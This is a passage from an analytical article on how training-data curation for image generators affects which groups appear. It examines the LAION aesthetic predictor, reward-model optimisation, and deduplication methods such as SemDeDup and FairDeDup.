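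This counts against the idea that removing any nudity at all ruins a model, but not against the users' claim about Stable Diffusion. Only 1.2% of the images were flagged, and nudity made up 28% of those, or about 0.3% of the dataset. The training images were also AI-generated, and Friedrich and colleagues didn't measure anatomy. The CMMD results showed that an overall quality score can barely change while particular concepts do.

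Their filtered model still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the test prompts, compared with 20.6% for the unfiltered one. Most of the prompts were designed to elicit such pictures. The researchers attribute much of the filtered model's unsafe output to its ability to combine things it learned from harmless images. Because concepts share images and visual features, removing one can damage related concepts and still leave the model able to reconstruct much of what was filtered out.

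To test the anatomy claim properly, researchers would have to train one model on a set of photographs with the nudity removed, and another on the same set with an equal number of random pictures of people removed instead. Raters who didn't know which model had made each image could then check the bodies for errors.

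## Whose taste does aesthetic ranking teach a model?

An aesthetic predictor discards images that people probably wouldn't like much, and it often discards far more than an NSFW classifier, which removes images because of what they show. In the pipeline that Aubin's team described, size and aesthetic cut-offs together left 3% of the images from the two largest web sources. Aesthetic predictors learn from ratings, so the raters' tastes help determine which pictures of people a text-to-image model learns from.

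The best-documented example is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, released in 2022. Developers used it to choose training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers use it to grade generated pictures.

### From an embedding to a score

The predictor's input is neither the picture itself nor its caption. As Schuhmann (2022) explains in *LAION-Aesthetics*, it takes the image's CLIP embedding, $u$, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

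$$s = w\cdot u + b$$

The score $s$ estimates how much people would say they like the image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to bring the scores close to real ratings. Schuhmann also tried more complex networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. He kept the simple version because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best to him.

With this formula, the gap between two groups' average scores follows directly from their average embeddings:

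$$\bar s_{\text{women}}-\bar s_{\text{men}} = w\cdot(\bar u_{\text{women}}-\bar u_{\text{men}})$$

Images of women can score higher even if the raters had no preference for them. If raters liked soft light, and CLIP's embeddings of softly lit pictures resemble its embeddings of pictures of women, the weights that raise the scores of softly lit pictures will also raise the scores of pictures of women.

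Schuhmann gave aesthetic scores to the 2.37 billion LAION-5B images that have English captions. About half of them, 1.2 billion, reached a score of 4.5. About 600 million reached 5, 12 million reached 6, and 625,000, or one in 3,800, reached 6.5.

A small gap in average scores matters more when the cut-off is high. Suppose images of women average 4.6 and images of men 4.5, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is roughly what LAION's counts imply. If there were equal numbers of each to start with, images of women would make up 53% of those scoring at least 4.5, 56% at a cut-off of 5 and 64% at 6.5. Removing only the worst images therefore shifts the balance much less than keeping only the best.

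### Who supplied the ratings

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the predictor's history from public code, datasets and an unlisted video they found through LAION's chat server. According to the video, Schuhmann built the predictor on his own. He trained it on three collections of rated images.

| Collection | Images | Share of images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
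|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 60% | members of a photography-contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

AVA's photographs and votes come from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site, and date from 2012 or earlier. Volunteers made and rated SAC's AI-generated pictures through a chat bot, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. SAC's documentation warns that the participants were probably mostly American and European, and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". Schuhmann added the logos to improve the scoring of images that contain text.

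Most pictures in SAC and LAION-Logos have only one rating, so training treated one person's opinion as the correct score. AVA's averages are much steadier, but they come from contest voters who judged how good a photograph was for a set theme. AVA's creators found that themes with negative emotions, such as fear, received lower scores overall. A predictor trained on those averages may learn to give grim subjects low scores, even in good photographs. Filtering by those scores could remove pictures of patients, mourners or people doing dangerous work, whatever group they belong to.

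Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and half give it 2, it gets the same 5.5 as a picture that everyone finds mildly pleasant. AVA's creators noticed that the photographs dividing voters tended to be unconventional. They published the full spread of votes for this reason, but the predictor learned only from the averages.

LAION's members knew the ratings were a weak point. In *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky call the three collections "limited" and announce a plan to gather ratings from a wider group of volunteers. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had not released a new aesthetic model as of January 2026.

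### What gets a high score

To find out what the predictor selects, Taylor and colleagues compared the 625,000 images that reach 6.5 with the 1.2 billion that reach 4.5. They searched the captions for identity terms and calculated each term's PMI with the higher subset. In this case, PMI compares two keep rates:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,\text{kept}) = \log\frac{k(t)}{k}$$

Here $k(t)$ is the share of images with the term $t$ in their captions that reach 6.5, and $k$ is the share of all images that do. A positive value means that images captioned with the term reach 6.5 more often than average.

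"Woman" and "women", counted together, had the highest PMI of any identity term and appeared in 15,706 of the remaining captions. Captions mentioning men survived less often. CLIP matching and NSFW classifiers tend to have the opposite effect on pictures of women. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also more likely to survive, and those mentioning Jews and Muslims less likely.

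LGBTQ+ terms survived less often than average and were very rare afterwards. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none.

Low counts don't show how much the predictor removed, since a term may have been rare to begin with. "Latino" and its variants appeared in 26 captions and had a PMI of −0.95, which means they survived at about 39% or 52% of the average rate, depending on the base of the logarithm. At the average rate, there would have been 50 to 67 such captions among 625,000. The predictor roughly halved their number, but most of the scarcity existed before filtering.

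"White" had the same PMI as "Latino" but appeared in 9,617 captions. Many of those must describe white walls and white dresses, and captions seldom mention that a person is white. For the same reason, the researchers are cautious about their finding that captions mentioning Asian or African people survived more often than those mentioning Europeans. The captions also leave out most of the people in the images. Only 15,706 captions, 2.5% of the subset, mention women, and many of the other images probably show women too.

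The mix of websites could explain part of the result for women. 25 sites supply 52% of the images above 6.5, compared with 36% of those above 4.5, and the higher subset has more sites where artists and photographers sell or share their work. If those sites show more women than online shops do, a predictor that gives professional photography higher scores would keep more women, even if it scored equally good portraits of men and women the same. The comparison also starts at 4.5, so it can't show who was in the lower-scoring half of the data.

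The team at Krea, an image-generation company, similarly found the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures, and bright images," as quoted in an August 2025 blog post (*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025)). The quoted passage gives no figures.

### The museum test

Taylor's team also scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and none of those came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The researchers say the predictor's scores reproduce an "imperial gaze", in which Western taste is the standard for all art.

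| Museum department | Images | Median score | Reached 6 | Reached 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
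| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The table only partly supports that description, because the departments also hold different kinds of object. Greek and Roman art, a foundation of the Western tradition, has the lowest median. European sculpture and decorative arts score almost the same as the African, ancient American and Oceanian collection, and they reach 6 less often than the Islamic works do. Nearly all of the 177 winners are flat pictures: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. So the predictor seems to favour paintings and prints over photographs of objects, which disadvantages cultures that the museum represents mainly through objects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that medium may explain part of the pattern.

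If a cut-off removes photographs of carved figures and keeps oil portraits, a text-to-image model trains on fewer African depictions of people, whether the cause is the culture or the medium. Separating these two causes would require comparing the same medium across cultures, such as Persian, Indian and European paintings of similar scenes.

In a second collection, of 81,444 mostly Western works from WikiArt, scores differ greatly between styles within one tradition. Landscapes, cityscapes and portraits make up 39% of the works but 73% of those that score at least 6.5. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 reach that score, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Taylor's team concludes that the score would be better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

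They also link the results for women to the "male gaze", the long habit of depicting women for the pleasure of male viewers. The WikiArt scores complicate this link too, because only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings (0.2%) reach 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits (4.9%). The predictor may favour attractive portraits of women, but there is no sign in the art scores that it rewards nudity.

### Did the preference reach Stable Diffusion?

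Taylor's team didn't train any models, so its audit can't show how the predictor affects generated pictures. Stable Diffusion seems to offer a natural comparison, because an early version was trained before the aesthetic selection began. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, version 1.1 trained on LAION-5B's English images and then on a high-resolution subset, with no aesthetic cut-off. The overview card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, says version 1.2 continued from there for 515,000 steps on images scoring above 5, and version 1.4 added 225,000 steps on similar data. More than 60% of version 1.4's training steps therefore used images the predictor had selected.

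Yet when Girrbach and colleagues used LAION-400M's captions to predict the share of women in the output, they found nearly the same $R^2$ for both versions. This similarity can't establish that aesthetic selection made no difference to gender in the output.

$R^2$ doesn't depend on where the fitted line lies. If version 1.1 drew women as 10% of sailors, 40% of clients and 70% of dancers, and version 1.4 drew them as 20%, 50% and 80%, the share of women would have risen ten points for every word, but $R^2$ would be the same. So $R^2$ doesn't measure an overall increase in women, which the caption audit would lead us to expect.

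The two versions could also differ on individual words. Both sets of results have a correlation of about 0.8 with the data. That alone guarantees only that their correlation with each other, $\rho$, is at least

$$\rho \ge 0.8\times 0.8-\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)} = 0.28$$

The real figure is surely much higher, since one version continues the other's training. But the published correlations don't rule out that "sailor" and "client" moved in opposite directions.

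A better test would compare the average share of women in the two versions' pictures for each word. It still would not isolate the predictor's effect, because version 1.4 had more training and its data also had to pass size and watermark checks. It would also miss changes in which women appear, such as a shift towards younger or more glamorous ones.

### Beauty, age and skin tone in newer models

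Two audits of finished models tested for such shifts. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compares 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 13,200 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompts described a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman. Some added a trait such as "trustworthy" or "unhappy", some added "attractive" or "unattractive", and the neutral prompts added nothing.

The researchers cropped each picture to the face and converted it into an embedding. For each kind of prompt, they then calculated

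$$L = \bar d_{\text{unattractive}} - \bar d_{\text{attractive}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance to the faces that the same model had drawn as "unattractive" or "attractive". If $L$ is positive, the faces look more like the attractive ones. In both models, intelligent, happy, sociable and trustworthy people generally looked more like the attractive faces, and people with the opposite traits looked more like the unattractive ones.

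The neutral faces are more directly relevant to aesthetic selection. In version 2.1, they were closer to the unattractive faces. In version 3.5, neutral women were closer to the attractive faces in CLIP embeddings, but neutral men were not. A separate correlation measure, based on embeddings from a face-recognition model, showed that White and Black men also moved towards attractiveness, but less than the women. An age classifier rated the newer model's faces as younger for both sexes.

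The paper attributes this narrowing to stricter curation, which is plausible but untested. Stability AI says little about the newer model's training data, and many other things changed between the two versions. The study shows that the model's images of an ordinary woman look more like its images of an attractive woman, but it includes no human judgements of whether those women are attractive.

The paper also reports that DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis tool, correctly labelled 51.1% of the neutral women from version 2.1 and 76.5% of those from version 3.5, while its accuracy for men was near 100% for both. If each model generated 50 women and 50 men, DeepFace would count about 26 women for the older model and 38 for the newer one. An auditor relying on it could mistake more conventionally feminine faces for a larger number of women. This error is less likely with another tool, FairFace,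 which recognised at least 96.8% of the neutral women from both models.

For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, researchers wrote 1,496 prompts about features such as noses, skin and hair, and generated 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. They recruited 60 women and non-binary people in the UK, all regular users of visual social media, to rate 1,200 of the pictures. Three people rated each one.

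The raters placed 86.5% of the pictures in the three lightest of six skin types and 74% in the 18-to-34 age range. They agreed fairly well on both, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.765 for skin type and 0.669 for age, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was only about 0.3 for whether a picture seemed to have a beauty filter or looked exaggeratedly ugly, so the findings about beauty are weaker.

Some prompts asked for features such as blue eyes, which would make light skin more likely whatever the training data contained. The study's title also overstates its results. The researchers expected the models to fail to draw features that people consider unattractive, but pictures of women from negatively worded prompts matched their descriptions best. The models did fail in some cases. For example, "a woman with narrow lips" produced women with fuller lips.

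Taste can also enter when a user generates a picture. F-Lite's developers suggest putting terms such as "deformed" and "disfigured face" in the negative prompt. The terms are meant to prevent drawing errors, but they may also steer the model away from people with facial differences. Neither audit can separate the effects of a predictor, the web and later tuning on its results.

### Reward models and later tuning

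After the main training, many developers tune the image model with a reward model, which scores generated pictures by how well they match the prompt or how much people are likely to prefer them. Others use a reward model to choose the best of several pictures. The LAION predictor can also serve as a reward model, so the taste that helped select the training data may influence the image model again.

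Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens when a program pursues a higher score. They left the image model unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which it starts:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\varepsilon+\eta\,\nabla J(\varepsilon),\qquad J(\varepsilon)=\lambda\,R(x)+K(\varepsilon)$$

Here $x$ is the picture that the model generates from that noise for a given prompt, $R$ is the picture's score, and $K$ is a penalty that constrains the noise. The gradient $\nabla J$ points in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Each step raises the score when $\lambda=1$ and lowers it when $\lambda=-1$. The method shows which way a reward model pushes a picture.

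PickScore was trained on users' choices between pictures. For prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", optimizing for a higher PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as NSFW by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Leu's team showed that NSFW classifiers can flag women too readily, so Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured visible skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Optimizing for the LAION predictor's score produced a similar gender gap in NSFW flags on one of the three image models.

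The race experiment used prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". The researchers searched for starting noise that led to people of different groups, then raised the score. Pictures of non-White people changed to show White people in 89.2% of cases with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. HPS and ImageReward are reward models trained on human preferences. Pictures that began with White people almost always still showed White people afterward.

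The method may partly explain the size of these shifts. If a model draws mostly White doctors by default, noise that leads to an Asian doctor is unusual, and almost any adjustment might bring back the default. But when the researchers lowered the score instead, the non-White groups were better preserved, which suggests the reward models do push in a particular direction. The racial labels come from CLIP embeddings, a method Hong's team found unreliable for some groups.

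A second test avoids the problem of unstable noise by scoring existing pictures that are meant to differ mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest scores and Asian people the lowest on average, even for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest". The reward models also tended to score men's faces higher for occupations held mostly by men in the US, and women's faces higher for those held mostly by women. This effect was weaker when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because the scores then depended on more than the face.

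A reward model that includes the prompt can give a picture of a female engineer a lower score because it rates her as a poor match for the word "engineer". The LAION predictor can't tie gender to an occupation in this way because its score doesn't depend on the prompt. A portrait gets the same score whether the prompt says "nurse" or "engineer". Filtering with the predictor can still create such ties indirectly, by removing more pictures of women in dim workshops than of women in bright studios.

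Small preferences in scoring can change who appears in the results even without optimisation. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and a program generates two pictures for each prompt and keeps the one with the higher score. Half of the pairs will show one man and one woman. If the man's picture scores higher in 60% of those pairs, men will appear in 55% of the results. If it always scores higher, they will appear in 75%. Developers who tune the model itself use other methods, which Abdel Magid and colleagues left for future work.

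### The case for aesthetic selection

People use image generators to get pictures they like, and a random sample of the web contains many that nobody would want to imitate. Ranking is an inexpensive way to remove them. The human-preference models are also trained on real choices. PickScore's data, for example, comes from people who typed their own prompts and picked the result they preferred. If users consistently choose the more polished portrait, a developer who ignores them will make a less popular product.

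*Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Offerman, 2023), offers some support for the LAION question, which asks people how much they like an image. The thesis tested whether this question is a poor way to measure aesthetics and found that it worked as well as alternatives with better theoretical grounding, and better than asking people to rank images. The raters' region made no measurable difference to their scores.

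These results come from small samples and cover only pictures of buildings, so they can't show that people everywhere agree about faces. Offerman also found that the predictor only partly matched human ratings, and that some of the disagreement was at the extremes. This is a particular problem for high cut-offs, because a developer who keeps only images above 6.5 relies entirely on extreme scores.

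Krea's developers make a similar distinction in the passage that *The Rise of Opinionated Models* quotes. They say aesthetic scorers are useful for removing bad images but warn that using them to find the best ones builds the scorer's biases into the model. They were arguing about style rather than fairness, but the bell-curve example leads to the same advice.

Preferences between individual pictures also don't determine what a whole set should look like. Someone might choose the younger of two doctors every time and still object to a model that never shows a doctor over 35. Raters who compare pictures one pair at a time can't express that objection. Using the same score to select training data and judge the resulting model makes this problem worse, because a model trained on high-scoring images will tend to earn high scores whether or not its users are happier.

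### More than one standard

One response is to collect ratings from more people, as LAION planned to do. The average would then depend less on 50 volunteers, but it would still combine conflicting tastes. Krea's developers give the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. A model tuned to their combined ratings may please neither. The developers therefore recommend using broad data for goals with a correct answer, such as anatomy or legible text, and deliberately choosing a particular taste when training for style.

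They followed this approach with FLUX.1 Krea, an open model released in 2025. The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls it "opinionated" and says it overcomes the oversaturated "AI look". Several models openly tuned to different tastes would give users a choice, but they would not necessarily be fairer, since a company could choose a style with distinctive lighting and entirely conventional faces.

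Taylor and colleagues want developers to drop the idea of a universal score for beauty and measure describable properties instead, such as photorealism or motion blur. The AVA dataset already includes labels for 14 photographic styles. A developer could then say that a dataset favours realistic photographs, and users could judge whether that suits them. The researchers doubt that companies will disclose this voluntarily, because admitting that different models suit different purposes makes it harder to advertise one as the best.

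They also warn against treating inclusion in the training data as the goal in every case. Women are more likely to appear in the high-scoring subset, but people also use image generators to make sexual pictures of women without their consent. The same subset draws heavily on the work of independent artists, who didn't agree to its use and may lose commissions to the models.

Alternatively, a developer could apply the score within each kind of picture, for example by keeping the top quarter of clinic photographs and the top quarter of studio portraits. The score would then rank the phone photograph of the Kenyan midwife against other pictures of clinics, not against fashion shoots. Contest voters on dpchallenge.com similarly judged photographs against others on the same theme. Ranking within each category could still favour younger midwives, so the developer would also have to compare the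 share of pictures kept across ages, skin tones and genders in each one.

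## Does removing near-duplicates help or hurt under-represented groups?

Developers remove near-duplicates to stop models from copying their training images and to save the computation of training on the same picture thousands of times. Although neither aim concerns who is in the pictures, this step can also keep a larger share of some groups' pictures than of others', because websites copy some pictures of people far more than others and software rates some people as more alike than others.

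### Deduplication in DALL·E 2

OpenAI tested how often early versions of DALL·E 2 reproduced training images by generating pictures for 50,000 training captions and inspecting the closest matches by hand. A few hundred of the pictures, less than 1%, were true copies, and almost all of those were simple graphics. OpenAI gives the example of a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, from a dataset that also contains the same clock showing two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

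The company decided to group similar images and keep one from each group. Comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so it first divided the dataset into 1,024 clusters of similar images and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a test on part of the data, this found 85% of all duplicate pairs. The others had fallen on opposite sides of a boundary between clusters. Clustering a different random sample puts the boundaries in different places, so OpenAI used five clusterings and searched all of them, which found 97%. (If each round had missed a random 15%, five rounds would have missed fewer than one pair in 10,000, so some pairs must be persistently hard to catch.)

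Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Many of the near-duplicates differed in meaningful ways, as the clocks do, and OpenAI worried that losing them would make the model worse. It trained one model on the full data and another on the deduplicated data, with the same settings, and human raters slightly preferred the second model. When OpenAI repeated its test for copied training images with 50,000 prompts, it found none, even after comparing each generated picture with the entire training set.

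### What later research found about copying

Finding no copies in 50,000 attempts doesn't prove that a model never copies. If the true rate of copying were one in 17,000, a test of that size would produce no copies about one time in 20.

Later researchers tested the training images most likely to be copied. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe the best-known attempt, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption. Among those 175 million pictures, they confirmed copies of 94 training images by a strict measure and 109 by eye. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) notes that the images recovered in this line of work include portraits, and that images with more copies in the training data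 were easier to extract.

The Stable Diffusion 3 paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), tested near-duplicate removal with two small models trained for the purpose. One was trained on data with exact copies removed, and the other on data with near-copies removed too. By Carlini's method, the second model had a fifth as many potentially memorised images as the first. The method flags a prompt when many of its pictures come out nearly identical, which suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it.

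Copying also has causes other than duplicates. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) found one in how Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes prompts. The model extends short prompts to a fixed length by repeating an end marker, whose embedding summarises the whole prompt. The repetition gives this summary too much influence, which pushes the model towards a single memorised picture. Hiding some of the repeated markers reduced copying without changing the training data. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues had earlier found that very specific captions also encourage copying.

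A model can also retain images that it rarely produces in normal use. Sharma and Martiniani repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it without a prompt. The process settled on memorised stock photographs, watermarks and pictures of living rooms from online shops. Sellers had pasted different artworks onto the wall in the same picture of a room, so the room appeared in the training data many times under captions about the art.

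Most of this research concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. According to Kim and No, nobody has yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that copying part of an image, such as one face in a new setting, is harder to detect than copying all of it. There is good evidence that deduplication reduces copying, but little public evidence about how much copying remains in current models.

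### How SemDeDup works

Developers can remove much more than copies. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, wanted to cut the cost of training by also removing semantic duplicates, such as the same product photograph with different margins and colours. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert every image into a CLIP embedding.
2. Divide the embeddings into 50,000 clusters.
3. Within each cluster, count two images as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least $1-\varepsilon$.
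4. From each group of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the centre of the cluster and remove the rest.

The search for near-duplicates doesn't use the captions. On 440 million LAION images, clustering cut the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to less than 5 trillion. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union's flag, and another contained 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

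Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models on the images left after deduplication. Removing 37% of the images didn't reduce accuracy on ImageNet, and removing half reduced it by less than half a percentage point. Training on half the data took about 5,770 hours of processor time instead of 11,541, and finding the duplicates took another 110.

But the researchers chose $\varepsilon$ to reach a target dataset size, not to match a definition of a duplicate. Setting it to 0.03 removes about 28% of the images. Removing half requires 0.124, which counts two images with a similarity of 0.876 as duplicates. As the threshold loosens, more of the matched pairs are different pictures of similar things rather than versions of one picture. The paper's example of such "semantically redundant" images is two golden retrievers in two parks. If the pictures show two surgeons instead, the one removed shows a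 different person from the one kept.

The risk also depends on the embedding. CLIP may place images of two different surgeons close together if the same caption would suit both. Copy-detection embeddings are trained to recognise altered versions of a single picture, which should keep different people further apart. Aubin and colleagues used a copy-detection embedding and inspected pairs at different similarity levels. Pairs above their threshold of 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while different frames from one series tended to fall below it and stay in the dataset. Deduplication removed 5.2 million images, only about 4.5% of the pool at that point.

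Even so, it made mistakes, such as matching two quotation cards with the same portrait but different text. The simpler fingerprints that Aubin's team uses for exact copies can also match images of a bee, a bird and a motocross rider, because each shows a small object on a plain background. Staff portraits taken against the same office wall might be wrongly matched too, although the paper doesn't report any such case.

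Aubin's team also chains matches together, so if picture A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group even if A and C are not very similar. The team then keeps the sharpest, highest-scoring image in each group, which makes sense for copies of one photograph but favours whoever had the more polished portrait when the group contains different people.

SemDeDup's approach has also been used on training data for generators. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which presents a family of video models, describes using it to remove about 30% of the training videos.

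### Two opposite effects on who appears

Suppose group $g$ appears in $N_g$ images, which the software sorts into $D_g$ sets of duplicates. An image without any duplicates counts as a set of one. If each set shows only one group and the software keeps one image per set, the keep rate is $k(g)=D_g/N_g$, and the group's share afterwards is

$$p'(g)=\frac{D_g}{\sum_h D_h}$$

After deduplication, the number of copies of each picture no longer matters, and a group's share of the dataset depends only on how many different pictures of it the software recognises.

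In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 images of doctors. Of these, 300 are copies of one stock photograph of a white male doctor, 500 are different photographs of other white doctors, and 200 are different photographs of Black doctors.

| | White doctors | Black doctors | Black doctors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| After removing only true copies | 501 | 200 | 29% |
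| After also merging the Black doctors in pairs | 501 | 100 | 17% |

Removing the copies helps because a stereotyped picture that websites have reused 300 times now counts once. But if the embedding also makes photographs of different Black doctors look like duplicates, the software will remove some of those too. Once it has removed more than about 75 of the 200, their share falls below the original 20%.

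True copies can also keep a small group visible. If the 200 images of Black doctors were copies of ten news photographs, perfect deduplication would leave ten pictures, a 2% share. The dataset would still show the same ten doctors, but a model would train on them much less often. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the aim is more pictures of Black doctors or more varied ones, and only new photographs would add variety.

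Removing near-duplicate images can also remove useful variation in their captions. Websites might use one photograph of a Black woman in scrubs to illustrate articles about doctors, nurses and patients. A deduplication method that ignores captions keeps only one copy of the photograph, so the model isn't trained on the other captions. Developers who write new captions after deduplication would have replaced the originals anyway.

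How often embeddings merge distinct people is unknown, but some recent evidence suggests that the risk differs between racial groups. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared the similarity of image embeddings within and between racial groups. In all three generators tested, images classified as showing Black people were more alike than those of any other group. In Flux Schnell, their facial embeddings were on average 0.110 more similar to each other than to those of other groups.

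This is weak support for the third row of the table. The pictures came from generators, which may draw Black people with less variety, so the result could reflect a flaw in the pictures, the embeddings or both. An average also doesn't show how many pairs would cross a threshold such as 0.876. Testing this would require real photographs of different people, matched for pose, clothing and background.

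### The FairDeDup experiment

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of how deduplication affects groups. They trained one CLIP model on all the LAION-400M images still online (about 375 million), another on the half that SemDeDup kept, and a third on a half chosen by FairDeDup, their modification of SemDeDup. Overall accuracy hardly differed. On ImageNet, the correct label was among the model's top five predictions 89.9% of the time with all the data and 89.7% with either half.

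The researchers used FACET, a collection of photographs in which reviewers had labelled each person's perceived gender, skin tone and age, and given them one of 52 roles, mostly occupations. They measured how often the model assigned the right role to people in each group. If it recognised 80% of the men in a role but only 50% of the women, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

| Gap in recognition (percentage points) | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
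|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average role | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, worst role | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter or darker skin, average role | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter or darker skin, worst role | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged or younger, average role | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged or younger, worst role | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged or older, average role | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
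| Middle-aged or older, worst role | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps. For skin tone, it widened the average gap but narrowed the worst one. It slightly narrowed all the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

The figures for the worst role may be unreliable because a role could be included with as few as 25 people from each group. In a group of 25, one person changes the recognition rate by 4 points, which is nearly the whole increase from 30.3 to 34.6. The paper also doesn't describe repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

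A second test used FairFace, the dataset of labelled faces. Slyman and colleagues gave each model 240 captions that say nothing about race, gender or age, such as "A photo of a smart person", and retrieved the 1,000 closest of about 11,000 faces. They compared each group's share of the results with its share of the dataset:

$$\text{skew}=\ln\frac{\text{share of the retrieved faces}}{\text{share of the dataset}}$$

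The table shows their average skews converted back into percentages. A value of 100% means a group appeared as often as expected from its share of the dataset.

| | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, least favoured group | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Gender, most favoured group | 113% | 117% | 113% |
| Race, least favoured group | 58% | 56% | 60% |
| Race, most favoured group | 154% | 149% | 145% |
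| Age, least favoured group | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Age, most favoured group | 127% | 125% | 134% |

SemDeDup again worsened gender bias on both measures. For race and age, the most favoured group lost some of its advantage, but the least favoured group also fell further behind. FairDeDup improved both measures for race, even compared with the full data, while its results for age were mixed. The gender finding is the most believable of the three because the effect was in the same direction in two different tests, though both used the same trained models.

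Slyman's team also deduplicated FACET itself and counted who was left. With SemDeDup, people outside the largest gender category fell from 32.9% of the images to 31.9%. The shares outside the largest skin-tone and age categories fell by 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points. FairDeDup recovered between about two fifths and three quarters of each loss. These shifts are smaller than the drop of two or three points in women's share that Hong's team found after CLIP filtering. Because FACET is a curated research collection, it probably has few pictures that websites have copied thousands of times, so this count would mostly miss the benefit of removing a reused stock photograph.

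### How FairDeDup chooses which image to keep

FairDeDup relies on a finding by Abbas and colleagues that accuracy hardly depends on which image is kept from a group of duplicates. If a random choice works as well as any other, a developer can instead keep images that improve representation.

Slyman and colleagues wrote 110 descriptions of people, such as "old Black woman" and "young Latino man". They put each one into three short captions and averaged the CLIP embeddings of those captions into a single embedding, $P_c$. Within each cluster, the program keeps a running average of how similar the images kept so far are to each description. It picks an unvisited image at random, finds the set $S$ of its duplicates, and identifies the description with the lowest running average:

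$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \operatorname{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{kept}}\ \mathrm{sim}(x,P_c)$$

It then keeps the image in $S$ most similar to $P_{c^*}$ and removes the others. If the images already kept from a cluster of medical staff match "old Black woman" less than any other description, it next keeps the duplicate that best fits that description.

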